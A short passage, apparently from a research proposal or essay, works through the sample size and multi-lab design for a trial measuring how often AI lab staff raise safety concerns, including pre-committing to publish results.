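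Running the trial for longer would reduce the number of teams needed, but only partly, because the same people would answer each quarter. Over four quarters, each team of eight would give 32 quarterly responses. If one person's answers across quarters are as similar as the answers of different teammates, the trial would need 57 teams per group, about half as many as a one-quarter trial. That is still around 900 people whose work could plausibly raise a safety concern, and a lab may not have that many.

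Several labs could run the same trial and combine the results, with each lab comparing only its own teams. An outside university could publish the difference between the groups without revealing how many concerns each lab's staff raised. The labs would have to agree beforehand to publish the results whatever they were, because a lab that learned its staff were withholding warnings would have a reason to hide it.
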